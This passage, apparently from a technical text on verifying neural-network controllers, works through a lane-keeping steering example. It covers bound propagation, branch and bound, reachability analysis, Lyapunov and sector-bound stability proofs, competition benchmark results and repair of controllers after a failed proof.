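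A verifier that answered every network query quickly would therefore also solve 3-SAT and every other problem in the class NP quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* includes a benchmark of 100 networks built in a similar way from 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution. Because the correct answers are known in advance, the benchmark exposes bugs in verifiers. The hardness result concerns the worst case, and a steering controller with two inputs is usually much easier to verify.

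### Interval bounds and linear envelopes

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, carries a range of values through each layer. With y between −0.4 and 0.4 m, the output of A lies between 0 and 0.102, that of B between 0 and 0.100, and that of C between 0 and 0.098. The spike is 250(A − 2B + C), so it lies between −50 and 50 rad, and the command lies within 50.06 rad of zero. This bound is correct but useless, since 50 rad is about eight full turns. It is so wide because the interval calculation allows A to take its largest value while B is zero, although both depend on the same y.

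CROWN keeps track of that dependence by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. For an input z between l and u, as before,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line is the same limit that the mixed-integer encoding gives when a may be fractional. An upper bound on the command needs the upper lines of A and C and, because B enters with a minus sign, the lower line of B. Carrying the linear part of the command exactly, this gives

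δ ≤ −0.15y + 62.5(y + 0.4) − 500α(y − 0.300)

The right-hand side is a straight line in y, so its maximum is at one end of the range. The basic form of CROWN sets α to 0 or 1 by a simple rule, which here gives α = 0 and a bound of 49.9 rad. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slope, here 0.125, which lowers the bound to 43.7 rad.

No choice of α gives a tighter bound. At y = 0.300 m the three envelopes, taken separately, allow A to be 0.089, C to be 0.086 and B to be 0, whereas the true values are 0.002, 0 and 0. The weight of 250 turns that slack into 43.7 rad. The lower bound is loose by the same amount, so the bounds don't establish whether the true command stays within 0.2 rad.

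In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing one layer of units at a time with lines until the bound is a linear function of the inputs alone. The slack builds up with each layer replaced. Ghalan and colleagues found that, for the same number of units, adding depth instead of width made the bounds on their steering networks 2.3 to 3.7 times wider.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the problem wherever the bounds are inconclusive, then bounds each part again. Most verifiers also run the network on a few inputs from each part, in case one is a counterexample. Halving the range of offsets and using the best linear envelopes on each half gives the following.

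| Offsets (m) | Bounds on δ (rad) | δ at the midpoint (rad) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 to 0.4 | −43.7 to 43.7 | 0 | split |
| −0.4 to 0 | 0 to 0.06 | 0.03 | proved |
| 0 to 0.4 | −37.3 to 37.5 | −0.03 | split |
| 0 to 0.2 | −0.03 to 0 | −0.015 | proved |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | −24.5 to 25.0 | 0.455 | counterexample |

The bounds become exact once a piece no longer touches the spike, because each of A, B and C is then either on or off throughout. The third midpoint lands on 0.300 m only because the numbers happen to be round. The command exceeds 0.2 rad over a band 2.0 mm wide, and after nine rounds of halving the pieces are 1.6 mm wide, so by then some midpoint must fall inside the band, wherever it lies. Only pieces that touch the spike need further splitting, which keeps the total number of pieces below 40.

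Interval bounds would make this search much slower. Beyond 0.302 m all three units are on and their contributions cancel, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for the cancellation. To show that the command is small there, the search would have to use pieces of about 0.3 mm, and it would need more than 300 of them to cover the range from 0.302 m to 0.4 m.

A verifier can also split on whether a unit is on or off. If A is off, then y is at most 0.298 m, so B and C must be off too and the limit holds. If A is on and B is off, the command is a linear formula whose maximum is 0.455 rad. Two splits are enough to decide whether the limit holds, however narrow the spike is. The tool α,β-CROWN tests many such splits in parallel on a graphics processor. It adds the inequality for each split, such as y − 0.298 ≤ 0, to the linear bound with a multiplier β, and adjusts β together with the slopes α.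 In 2025 its developers added a step that uses the bounds to discard parts of the input set already known to be safe. They report that this cut the size of the problem and the running time by more than half on some control problems.

Splitting the input ranges works well when a network has few inputs, but splitting on its units suits images with thousands of pixels. Ghalan and colleagues varied a single number for each camera position. They cut its range into 16 parts and used basic CROWN to bound the network's output on each part. With only four parts, one bound exceeded the permitted steering error by 7%. Searching for better slopes for CROWN's linear bounds took far longer and hardly helped. Everett describes a method that uses simulation to decide where to split. It first samples the network's outputs, then stops splitting any part whose bounds already lie inside the sampled range.

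Mixed-integer search, Reluplex and unit splitting are complete for ReLU networks, given exact arithmetic and enough time, because the number of cases is finite. Interval bounds and CROWN without splitting are sound but incomplete. Splitting only the inputs also reaches an answer eventually, unless the largest command exactly equals the limit. The bounds may then keep approaching the limit without ever reaching it.

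### An improbable input is no harder to find

The query contains no probabilities, so a bound on a piece covers every offset in it, however rarely the car visits that offset. Suppose the offset at each reading followed a normal distribution around the lane's centre with a standard deviation of 5 cm. About one reading in 4 billion would then fall in the 2 mm band around 0.300 m, or one in 26 years of continuous driving. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, readings would fall in the band far more often, but the verifier would carry out the same steps.

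Finding a narrower defect by splitting the inputs takes only slightly more work. A spike one tenth as wide needs three or four more rounds of halving, whereas random sampling needs ten times as many points. With many inputs this advantage can disappear, because the number of pieces may grow exponentially.

The verifier does not account for how likely each input is, so it reports a counterexample that the car will never encounter in the same way as one that it encounters daily. Telling them apart requires a separate estimate of how often such inputs occur. Finding out whether the bad command takes the car out of its lane also requires a separate check.

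### Proved, counterexample or undecided

A proof covers the whole input set, and a counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it, except in borderline cases where rounding can change the result. Any other outcome, including a timeout, counts as undecided. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring system in which a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided case earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

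A timeout is no evidence of safety, because the property may be true but slow to prove, or a counterexample may lie in a piece that the search hasn't reached. The time limit is often chosen for convenience. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu query so that the whole set would fit into six hours, although the original verification times ranged from seconds to days. An unfinished run is still useful if the tool keeps its list of open pieces. For example, if the search of the steering controller is stopped after one split, it has proved the limit for all offsets from −0.4 to 0 m and left the rest open. An engineer can give the open pieces more time or concentrate simulation on them.

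Some tools return UNSAT without a proof. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, refines the most extreme ones by local optimisation, and returns UNSAT if none reaches the limit. Its developers call these results high-confidence but unsound. Under the main scoring of VNN-COMP 2025, SobolBox had 55 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while no other tool had more than five.

### Choosing the input set

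The input set determines what a proof means. For a controller that reads the car's state, the set is a range for each variable, and the limit on the command has to suit those ranges. With the heading error fixed at zero, a command of 0.2 rad is clearly excessive. If the set also included heading errors of 0.3 rad, the verifier would return a counterexample in which the car points 0.3 rad outward and the controller commands −0.24 rad. That command does break the limit, but it is correct steering. Fixing the heading error at zero avoids this problem, but the proof then excludes every car that isn't parallel to the lane.

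Choosing the input set is harder for camera images, because nobody can write down all the pictures a road might produce. The most common choice is a small ball around one recorded image, in which every pixel may change independently by up to a fixed amount ε. A vision benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025 uses ε = 1/255, a single brightness level, on images of 3,072 numbers. Such balls cover slight sensor noise and small deliberate tampering, but leave out most of what happens on a road. Moving the camera 5 cm sideways, for example, usually takes the image far outside the ball, because pixels along the edges of lane markings turn from dark to bright. Enlarging the ball doesn't solve this. As Ghalan and colleagues point out, a ball large enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera can form, and a counterexample may be one of those.

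A physically parameterised family contains only images that some real cause could produce, at least approximately. The parameter might be brightness, camera position, or the strength of fog or darkness, which Ghalan and colleagues vary by blending two rendered frames. The set then has one or two dimensions instead of thousands, so splitting it takes little computation. The family leaves out any cause that has no parameter, such as a wet road or a second vehicle. It may also be inaccurate between the images that define it.

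How the family is described to the verifier also matters. MetaRoom, another benchmark in the 2025 competition, concerns movements of a camera in a room. It records the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during a movement and gives the verifier those ranges. The ranges don't capture how the pixels change together, so they again include many impossible images. The movements are tiny, such as 10 micrometres forward or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, so a proof at that scale does not cover the 9 cm that a drifting car can move between two steering commands.

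A learned image generator can describe richer variation. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, a generator turns four numbers into a picture of a taxiway, and a controller steers an aircraft from that picture. Two of the numbers are the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, and the other two represent changes in the surroundings. The generator and controller together form one network from the aircraft's state to its command, so the verifier can check ranges of position directly. The benchmark applies conservative linearisation to the controller instead of the plant, by checking whether the command stays within a fixed margin of a linear formula in each region of states.

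A proof about the joined network covers only pictures that the generator can draw. If no training picture showed a faded marking, the generator will probably never draw one, whatever values its four inputs take. It may also draw a picture that doesn't match the position it was given. The controller could then give a bad command only because the picture is wrong, or a good command where a real photograph would have caused a failure. Another benchmark, cGAN, tests for such mismatches by checking whether a second network recovers the requested distance from the generated picture.

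### The size of network that current tools handle

VNN-COMP runs all tools on computers of equal cost. By 2025 the leading tools had converged on linear bound propagation combined with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 queries in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It won again in 2026 against twelve other tools, in a main track that had grown to 3,373 queries.

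| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 |
| cersyve | safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 |
| ACAS Xu | turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| LinearizeNN | taxiing from generated images | 203,000 | 4 | 60 |
| CIFAR-100 | labelling small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
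| VGGNet-16 | labelling large photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 |

The organisers set these sizes, and a network's inclusion in the table doesn't mean that any tool settled every query. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGGNet-16 queries let only one pixel vary, which fixes most units in one state and leaves little to search. The vision transformers in the competition have fewer than 80,000 parameters, because their designers made them shallow and narrow to keep verification feasible. The steering networks of Ghalan and colleagues, with up to 101,888 ReLU units, took a few minutes to verify per driving condition on one graphics processor, but only one number varied at each camera position. The same networks would be much harder to verify if every pixel could vary.

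Simple methods have some success. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in 2026, came ninth of thirteen. It looks for a counterexample by following the slope of the output, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if those fail. The tools are also changing quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that the developers of vibecheck, the runner-up, produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Even when a method is sound, a bug in the program that implements it can produce a false proof, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The competition can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the correct answer is known in advance.

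Training can also make a network easier to verify. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) compute CROWN bounds on the vehicle's future states during training and penalise the controller when those bounds are wide. They trained two controllers for a simple simulated vehicle, one with a heavy penalty and one with a light one. The vehicles moved almost identically, but the heavy penalty gave much tighter bounds, so a fast, incomplete verifier could give useful results. Such a penalty would also discourage the spike in the steering controller, even if sampled driving never reached the 2 mm band. The first CROWN bound over the whole range is 43.7 rad, and reducing it would mean reducing the large weights that create the spike.

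## From single commands to whole trajectories

Whether a bad command matters depends on where it takes the car. Forward reachability answers this by following a whole set of states through the closed loop. At every reading the verifier does the following:

1. It bounds the controller's commands over the current set.
2. It pushes the set and the commands through the linear step equations.
3. It enlarges the result to cover the remainder and the motion between readings.
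4. It compares the enlarged set with the unsafe states, then starts again from the set at the next reading.

Suppose the car starts anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4 m, parallel to the lane. The commands over this set range from −0.060 to 0.455 rad. If the verifier combines every offset with every command, y′ = y + 0.532δ lies between −0.432 and 0.642 m. The true range under the linear equations is −0.368 to 0.542 m. To reach 0.642 m, a car starting at 0.4 m would have to receive the command meant for 0.300 m, which cannot happen.

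### How the sets grow

The same loss occurs at every step and compounds. The table covers cars that start within 0.2 m of the centre, too close to reach the spike, and its calculations omit both the controller's spike and the remainder. The second method substitutes the formula for δ into the step equations before computing ranges. This keeps the link between state and command, but the method still stores the result as a box.

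| Time (s) | True largest offset (m) | Box, command linked to state (m) | Box, command unlinked (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.216 |
| 0.4 | 0.145 | 0.194 | 0.273 |
| 0.6 | 0.098 | 0.213 | 0.395 |
| 0.8 | 0.054 | 0.238 | 0.630 |
| 1.0 | 0.019 | 0.267 | 1.06 |
| 2.0 | 0.019 | 0.477 | 17.4 |

Every car in the set steers back to the centre, yet the unlinked box leaves the lane within a second. The linked box grows more slowly, but it still grows by about 12% per step because it treats offset and heading as unrelated. It reaches 0.300 m after 1.2 s. If the spike were restored, the verifier would then have to allow for a command that none of these cars ever receives.

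A zonotope avoids this loss for a linear loop. It consists of a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. The starting set needs one vector, (0.2, 0), which the first step turns into (0.184, −0.018). The negative second entry means that a car on the left is heading right, so the first column of the table comes out exactly. But each step's remainder adds more vectors, so their number keeps growing. Tools occasionally replace the smallest vectors with a box, which brings back some of the loss.

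Several other shapes keep more of the link when the loop is nonlinear. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the ones that current tools use. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products and powers of the multipliers. NNV uses star sets, which add linear inequalities between the multipliers. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach follow the plant with Taylor models, which write each state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the error. Computing with these shapes takes longer than computing with boxes, but they may save the verifier from splitting the starting set into many pieces.

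Bends in the network cause a separate difficulty. When a set crosses a bend, the verifier can either enclose the unit between straight lines, which loses accuracy, or avoid that loss by cutting the set at the bend. Cutting the 0.8 m starting set at 0.298, 0.300 and 0.302 m gives four pieces. The piece from 0.298 to 0.300 m is only 2 mm long, but one step later it stretches from 0.274 to 0.542 m, so it crosses the spike again and needs more cuts. A fixed grid of boxes 1 mm wide would be wasteful. It would need 800 boxes with the heading fixed at zero, and 160,000 if the heading could also vary by 0.1 rad either way and the grid used steps of 0.001 rad.

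### The failing trajectories

Following the pieces exactly leads to two main groups of failures. The table gives one trajectory from each, under the linear equations.

| Time (s) | Offset (m) | Heading (rad) | Command (rad) | Offset (m) | Heading (rad) | Command (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.455 | 0.326 | 0 | −0.049 |
| 0.2 | 0.542 | 0.271 | −0.298 | 0.300 | −0.029 | 0.478 |
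| 0.4 | 0.868 | 0.093 | −0.205 | 0.502 | 0.255 | −0.280 |
| 0.6 | 0.926 | −0.028 | −0.116 | 0.810 | 0.089 | −0.193 |

The car that starts at 0.300 m is past the limit of 0.668 m at the second reading after the start, as it was under the nonlinear equations. The car that starts at 0.326 m receives a good first command, which brings it to 0.300 m at the next reading. The spike there then sends it out of the lane one step later than the first car. The nonlinear equations give 0.85 m where the linearised model gives 0.81 m. A search of single commands with zero heading error would not flag 0.326 m.

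Any start between about 0.2993 and 0.3007 m fails in the first way, and any start between about 0.3254 and 0.3266 m fails in the second. Together these intervals cover 2.6 mm, or 0.3% of the starting set. Starts also fail in intervals only a few micrometres wide near the edges of the spike. For example, a car at 0.2982 m is at the foot of the spike and receives a command close to zero. It barely moves, reads 0.300 m at the next step and receives the spike's full command. Feedback thus turns the controller's single defect into many separate sets of failing starts.

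### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe states and computes which states lead to them. For the left-hand side of the lane, the unsafe states are those with y > 0.668 m. Away from the spike, a car will be there at the next reading if

0.920y + 1.362ψ > 0.668

This is a half-plane of states. The next step back is to find which parallel cars near 0.300 m enter it. A car at 0.300 m with command δ satisfies the inequality one step later if 0.276 + 1.300δ > 0.668, which means δ > 0.301 rad. The spike produces such a command within 0.61 mm of its peak. Allowing for cars that cross the line a little later widens this to 0.69 mm, the interval found above. Going back one more step, the verifier finds the offsets near 0.326 m, which lead into this region.

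The backward search finds failing starts without a declared starting set. It would also find an interval near 0.414 m, from which the car reaches the spike after two good commands. The forward search missed that interval because its starting set ended at 0.4 m. If an over-approximation of the backward set doesn't overlap the declared starting set, the closed loop is safe for the number of steps covered.

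Computing backwards has its own difficulties. The verifier must find all inputs for which a network's output falls in a given range, and these inputs can form many separate regions. The unsafe set is also often unbounded. If a closed loop brings trajectories together, they spread apart when computed backwards. In the measure D defined earlier, the car's closed loop shrinks distances by a factor of 0.777 per step, so an error in the backward set grows by a factor of 1.29 with each step backwards.

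Backward reachability for a fixed controller differs from finding the losing set, the states from which no possible commands can prevent a failure. If the steering cannot exceed 0.5 rad, a car at 0.542 m with a heading of 0.271 rad is already in the losing set, because even full steering towards the centre leaves it at 0.76 m one step later.

### Eigenvalues and their limits

The analysis so far covers a fixed number of steps. One way to get a guarantee for all time is to continue the forward computation until the new set lies inside the sets already covered, because the car can then reach no new states. Kresse and colleagues use this test and call the result an inductive fixed point.

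Control engineers traditionally use eigenvalues instead. For the car without its spike, the linearised closed loop has eigenvalues 0.722 ± 0.287i. Their absolute value, 0.777, is below 1, so small deviations from the lane's centre die out. The spike doesn't change this result, because linearising around y = 0 uses only the controller's slope at zero. The eigenvalues prove that some region around the centre is stable, but they do not give its size.

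The eigenvalue test cannot be used at a bend in a ReLU network, because the network has no single slope there. Setting all the constants bᵢ to zero is a convenient way to make the network output zero at the origin, but it also makes every unit in the first layer bend there. In the lane-keeping controller, the bends of ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) cancel exactly, but this requires two exactly equal weights, which training would rarely produce. Without that cancellation, the engineer has a different matrix on each side of the bend. Checking the eigenvalues of both is not enough, because a system that switches between two stable linear laws can be unstable.

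Stability and safety are also different properties. Under the linear equations, the car that starts at 0.300 m drifts out to 0.93 m and then returns to the centre of the lane. A stability analysis could correctly count that start as good, even though the car left its lane on the way.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state. It is zero at the operating point, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If V falls throughout the region where V ≤ c, a car that starts in that region never leaves it and converges to the operating point. The verifier only has to check one step from each state, so it can prove this for infinitely long trajectories without computing any.

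For the car, V = D² is a Lyapunov function when the spike is absent. With the spike, a verifier would find a counterexample at y = 0.300 m and ψ = 0, where one step raises D from 0.30 to 1.44. Restricting the region to D ≤ 0.245 avoids this, because all offsets are then below 0.298 m, outside the spike's range. A car parallel to the lane is in this region if it is within 24.5 cm of the centre. The linear loop takes D from 0.245 to 0.190 or less, and the remainder can add at most 0.0034, since all angles in the region stay below 0.1 rad. Every car that starts in the region therefore stays in it forever, even under the nonlinear equations.

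The function D came from the eigenvalues of an almost entirely linear loop. A network with dozens of nonlinear units needs a systematic method. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) provides one for a linear plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), where u is the network's command.

They replace each unit's nonlinear function φ with a sector bound, which says that φ lies between two straight lines of slopes α and β through the unit's value at the operating point. If Δv is the change in the unit's input from that point and Δw the change in its output, this is

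(Δw − αΔv)(βΔv − Δw) ≥ 0

Both ReLU and the smooth function tanh satisfy it with α = 0 and β = 1. That range is often too wide to prove anything, but limiting the input can narrow it. For tanh with inputs between −0.6 and 0.6, α rises to 0.895. For a ReLU unit that bends at the operating point, the range stays at 0 to 1 even when the input is limited.

The theorem looks for a Lyapunov function of the form V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*), where x* is the operating point and P is a positive definite matrix. It requires non-negative weights λᵢ, one for each unit, such that

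V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + Σ λᵢ(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) < 0

for every combination of x and w except the operating point itself. The sector bounds make the sum non-negative, so V must fall. The left side is quadratic in the state and the unit outputs, which means that the condition amounts to a single matrix being negative definite.

A second condition keeps the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 inside the region where the sector bounds hold. It requires WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ rᵢ² for each unit in the first layer, where Wᵢ is the unit's row of weights and rᵢ is the permitted change in its input. If both conditions hold, every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid stays in it and converges to x*. To use the result as a safety proof for the car, an engineer must also check that the ellipsoid fits inside the lane.

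A computer can search for P and λ by semidefinite programming, which is convex, so the search does not get stuck in local optima. The engineer still has to choose the input limits. Tighter limits give sharper sector bounds but confine the ellipsoid to a smaller region. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of values and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid. The loop may still be stable even if no value gives a proof of stability.

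Sector bounds treat each unit separately, so they have the same weakness as the interval and CROWN bounds on the spike. If the offset may reach 0.4 m, unit A alone has a sector from 0 to 0.255. The unit's weight is 250, so this sector admits a controller that steers outwards at 64 rad per metre. The theorem requires P to work for every function within the sectors, so no P can exist. The ellipsoid must therefore end at about 0.298 m, even though only a few millimetres of the offsets beyond that are harmful.

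### Perturbations that stand for unmodelled dynamics

A second theorem in the same paper adds a perturbation Δ to the linear plant. Δ takes a signal from the plant, such as the steering command, and feeds another signal back. The engineer specifies only a quadratic inequality, summed over time, that Δ's input and output must satisfy. A proof then covers every Δ that satisfies the inequality, whether it represents a delay, a limit on the steering or dynamics that the model omits.

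Yin and colleagues use this idea to handle a nonlinear plant, an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a motor limited to 0.7 Nm. Its controller has two layers of 32 tanh units and was trained by reinforcement learning. They write sin θ as θ − q and treat q as the perturbation. For angles up to 0.73 rad (42 degrees), q lies between 0 and 0.087θ. They express the motor's limit as another sector bound and compute an ellipsoid of starting states from which the pendulum settles upright.

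Conservative linearisation bounded the car's remainder by a fixed number, such as 0.119 m/s. A disturbance of fixed size can move the car even when it is at the centre of the lane, so convergence can't be proved with this bound. The bound on q, by contrast, shrinks with θ. The car's remainder can be bounded in the same way, because for headings ψ and commands δ up to 0.3 rad, ψ − sin ψ is at most 1.5% of ψ and tan δ − δ is at most 3.1% of δ.

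The second example is close to the lane-keeping problem. A 1,670 kg car travels at 28 m/s (about 100 km/h), steered by a network the same size as the pendulum's. The linear model includes the sideways stiffness of the tyres, and its four state variables are the lateral position, the heading error and their rates of change. The steering saturates at 30 degrees. Yin and colleagues represent an imperfect actuator with an unknown linear system between the command and the wheels. Its output can be up to 10% of the command in size.

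They analysed this car twice, first with sector bounds alone and then with added limits on the slope of tanh, which relate each unit's output at one time step to its output at the next. Adding the slope limits raised the determinant of P⁻¹ from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so it grew by about 85%. The analysis also worked with looser input limits, up to 1.4 instead of 0.67. The slope limits add one state variable per unit, 64 in this case, which slows the optimisation.

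The guarantee holds only for the perturbations the engineer has allowed for. If the analysis allows for actuator errors of up to 10%, the guarantee does not apply to an actuator that is 15% off. The theorem also assumes that a zero input to the perturbation Δ gives a zero output, which excludes a constant crosswind or a steering sensor with a fixed offset. The training included bends with radii as small as 200 m, but the analysis covers only a straight road.

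### Lyapunov functions that are networks themselves

An ellipsoid can be a poor fit to the region that a controller stabilises. A second network, usually trained together with the controller, can serve as a more flexible Lyapunov function V. The training penalises states where V fails to fall, but it checks only samples, so a verifier must then check all states in the region. If the plant is linear or has piecewise-linear bounds, V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) is the output of one larger network. The verifier can then use branch and bound to search for states where V fails to fall, just as it searches for bad commands.

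Close to the operating point, the Lyapunov function V barely decreases, so any slack in the bounds hides the decrease. The proof therefore normally leaves out a small neighbourhood around that point, which needs a separate argument. The verifier must also prove that no trajectory leaves the region it has searched. A related certificate, the barrier function, does not require convergence. It only has to separate the starting states from the unsafe ones by a boundary that no trajectory crosses.

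Checks like these have become standard test problems for network verifiers. Examples include the LSNC-ReLU and cersyve benchmarks of VNN-COMP 2025. Their networks are small, but the problems are difficult because the verifier must cover a whole region of states.

### What current tools can verify

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify continuous systems, has a category for neural controllers in closed loop. Its organisers used the same 12 benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 and ran all tools on the same type of server. The table gives the 2026 times in seconds for three tools, taken from *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). "Not verified" means that the result was inconclusive or that the tool has no result for that benchmark.

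| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, a cart with a rotating weight (ReLU) | 4 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 11 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 20 | not verified | 67 | 825 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | not verified |
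| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | not verified |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 227 (smaller starting set) | not verified | not verified |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not verified | not verified | not verified |

The tools performed very differently on the quadrotor. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour, while CORA took half a minute. In 2025 JuliaReach could prove the property only after shrinking the starting set to a hundredth of its width in each of the six variables that vary. On the double pendulum, CORA failed, while CROWN-Reach succeeded with 225 parts and JuliaReach with 72. No tool is best on every problem, and an inconclusive result from one is weak evidence about the controller.

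Both navigation controllers steer a simple robot around an obstacle. The first was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the second was trained on sets of states instead of single states to make it less sensitive to small changes. CROWN-Reach needed 640 parts to verify the first controller and 25 to verify the second. CORA took 412 seconds for the first and 2.3 seconds for the second.

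Only the docking benchmark has a plant that is linear to begin with, and no tool has solved it as specified. A spacecraft approaches another and must keep its speed below a limit that depends on the distance between them. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit for the failures. CORA's developers report that the reachable set grows rapidly even though the simulated runs look stable. The starting set also leaves very little margin. At its worst corner the spacecraft moves at 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so a tiny over-approximation is enough to spoil the proof. JuliaReach succeeded when its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which widened the margin at that corner to about 0.2 m/s.

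The cart-pole benchmark is hard to verify because its controller acts every 0.02 s for 10 s, and each of the 500 steps can add some over-approximation. CORA verified it only from a starting set with each side cut to 40% of its original length, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

Some benchmarks have unsafe controllers, and the tools usually found a failure within seconds by simulating a few runs. For instance, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both found that the second double-pendulum controller fails from the corner of the starting set where all four variables are largest. Once CORA has found a failing run, it encloses that run in a reachable set, so that rounding errors in the simulation cannot produce a false alarm.

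One disagreement between tools came from a small difference in how they modelled the timing of the single pendulum's controller. The controller is supposed to update its command every 0.05 s, and with that timing CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified it. A fourth tool, immrax, supports only controllers that respond continuously. Under that assumption the same network fails, because a pendulum released from the upper corner of the starting set doesn't reach the target range in time. Both results are correct for their models.

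In 2026, no tool settled a benchmark that it had left open in 2025, although JuliaReach became about three times faster on several. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, judged the results of all four participating tools repeatable. The networks remain small. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, the largest has at most a thousand units and five hidden layers, well below what verifiers can handle when they check a network without its plant.

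### Repair after a failed proof

When a proof fails, a developer can retrain the controller or change only the commands responsible. Retraining adjusts weights that affect every state, so it can fix one failure and introduce another, and the developer has to verify the whole controller again. A local change avoids these problems, but the command to change may come several steps before the failure. In the running example, the car is already in the losing set one step after it meets the spike, so only the command at 0.300 m is worth changing.

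ReachECO, the repair method of Kresse and colleagues, automates this reasoning. It computes reachable sets forwards until one of them contains an unsafe state. It then checks whether any other command at that step keeps the car safe. If none does, it moves back one step and searches for commands that keep the car safe for one step longer. It adds the states it proves hopeless to an estimate of the losing set, so that it doesn't examine them twice. A constraint solver then looks for a single controller that meets all the resulting requirements and stays close to the original.

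The method applies to controllers that give one constant command in each cell of a grid. Kresse and colleagues use a type that can be trained by gradient descent but reduces to a Boolean circuit. The command within each cell is known exactly, so the verifier loses no precision when it bounds the commands. A repair adds a small correction circuit for the affected cells and leaves every other command unchanged. Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns as repaired is safe for the stated number of steps, and that the procedure always terminates, though it may end with "unknown".

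They compared it with retraining, using a cruise-control task in which a car must not hit the slower car ahead. The exact losing set is known for this task, so methods that need this set could use it.

| Method | Losing set given | Time (s) | Commands changed | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | 2 | 8.2% | yes |
| Fine-tuning the same type of controller | yes | 25 | 96.9% | yes |
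| Fine-tuning a ReLU network | yes | 1,760 | 47.8% | yes |
| ReachECO | no | 19 | 12.6% | yes |
| Further reinforcement learning on a ReLU network | no | 47 | 41.4% | no |

The further reinforcement learning ran for 200,000 time steps. In some runs the reward dropped sharply, and none of the resulting controllers was safe in every simulated test. ReachECO repaired all five of its controllers and certified them for unlimited time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The comparison is not entirely even, because the ReLU networks started out safer than the grid controllers. A fifth method, which patches a ReLU network locally, changed only 1.2% of the commands, but the available verifier could not process the patched network.

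ReachECO also repaired three controllers for a version of the docking task, changing fewer than 0.001% of the cells in the one that had behaved worst in simulation. These were grid controllers trained for the purpose, so the competition's docking benchmark remains open. The search takes a lot of computation when a mistake comes many steps before its consequence. All the test problems had few state variables.

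In the third task, a small robot avoids an obstacle. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and obtained a proof. The simulated runs had almost never visited several of those cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the changes removed rare failures that the simulations had missed or only spurious failures created by the over-approximation.

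## When a result on the linear model holds for the real vehicle

Kresse and colleagues' remaining doubt applies to every result on a simplified model. It arises for the lane-keeping car because the linear equations differ from the nonlinear ones, the nonlinear equations differ from the car, and the proof uses exact arithmetic while the car's computer does not.

An engineer can prove a bound on the difference between the linear and nonlinear equations, because both are written down. Proof can also bound rounding errors once the code and the number format are fixed. But nobody has a complete set of equations for a car, so proof cannot bound the difference between the equations and the car. That difference has to be measured, and the measurements apply only to the conditions in which they were taken.

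### What to do with each result

| Result on the linear model | Remainder included | Remainder omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety | Holds for the nonlinear equations over the declared set. Compare those equations with the vehicle next. | May be false. Bound the remainder and repeat the search. |
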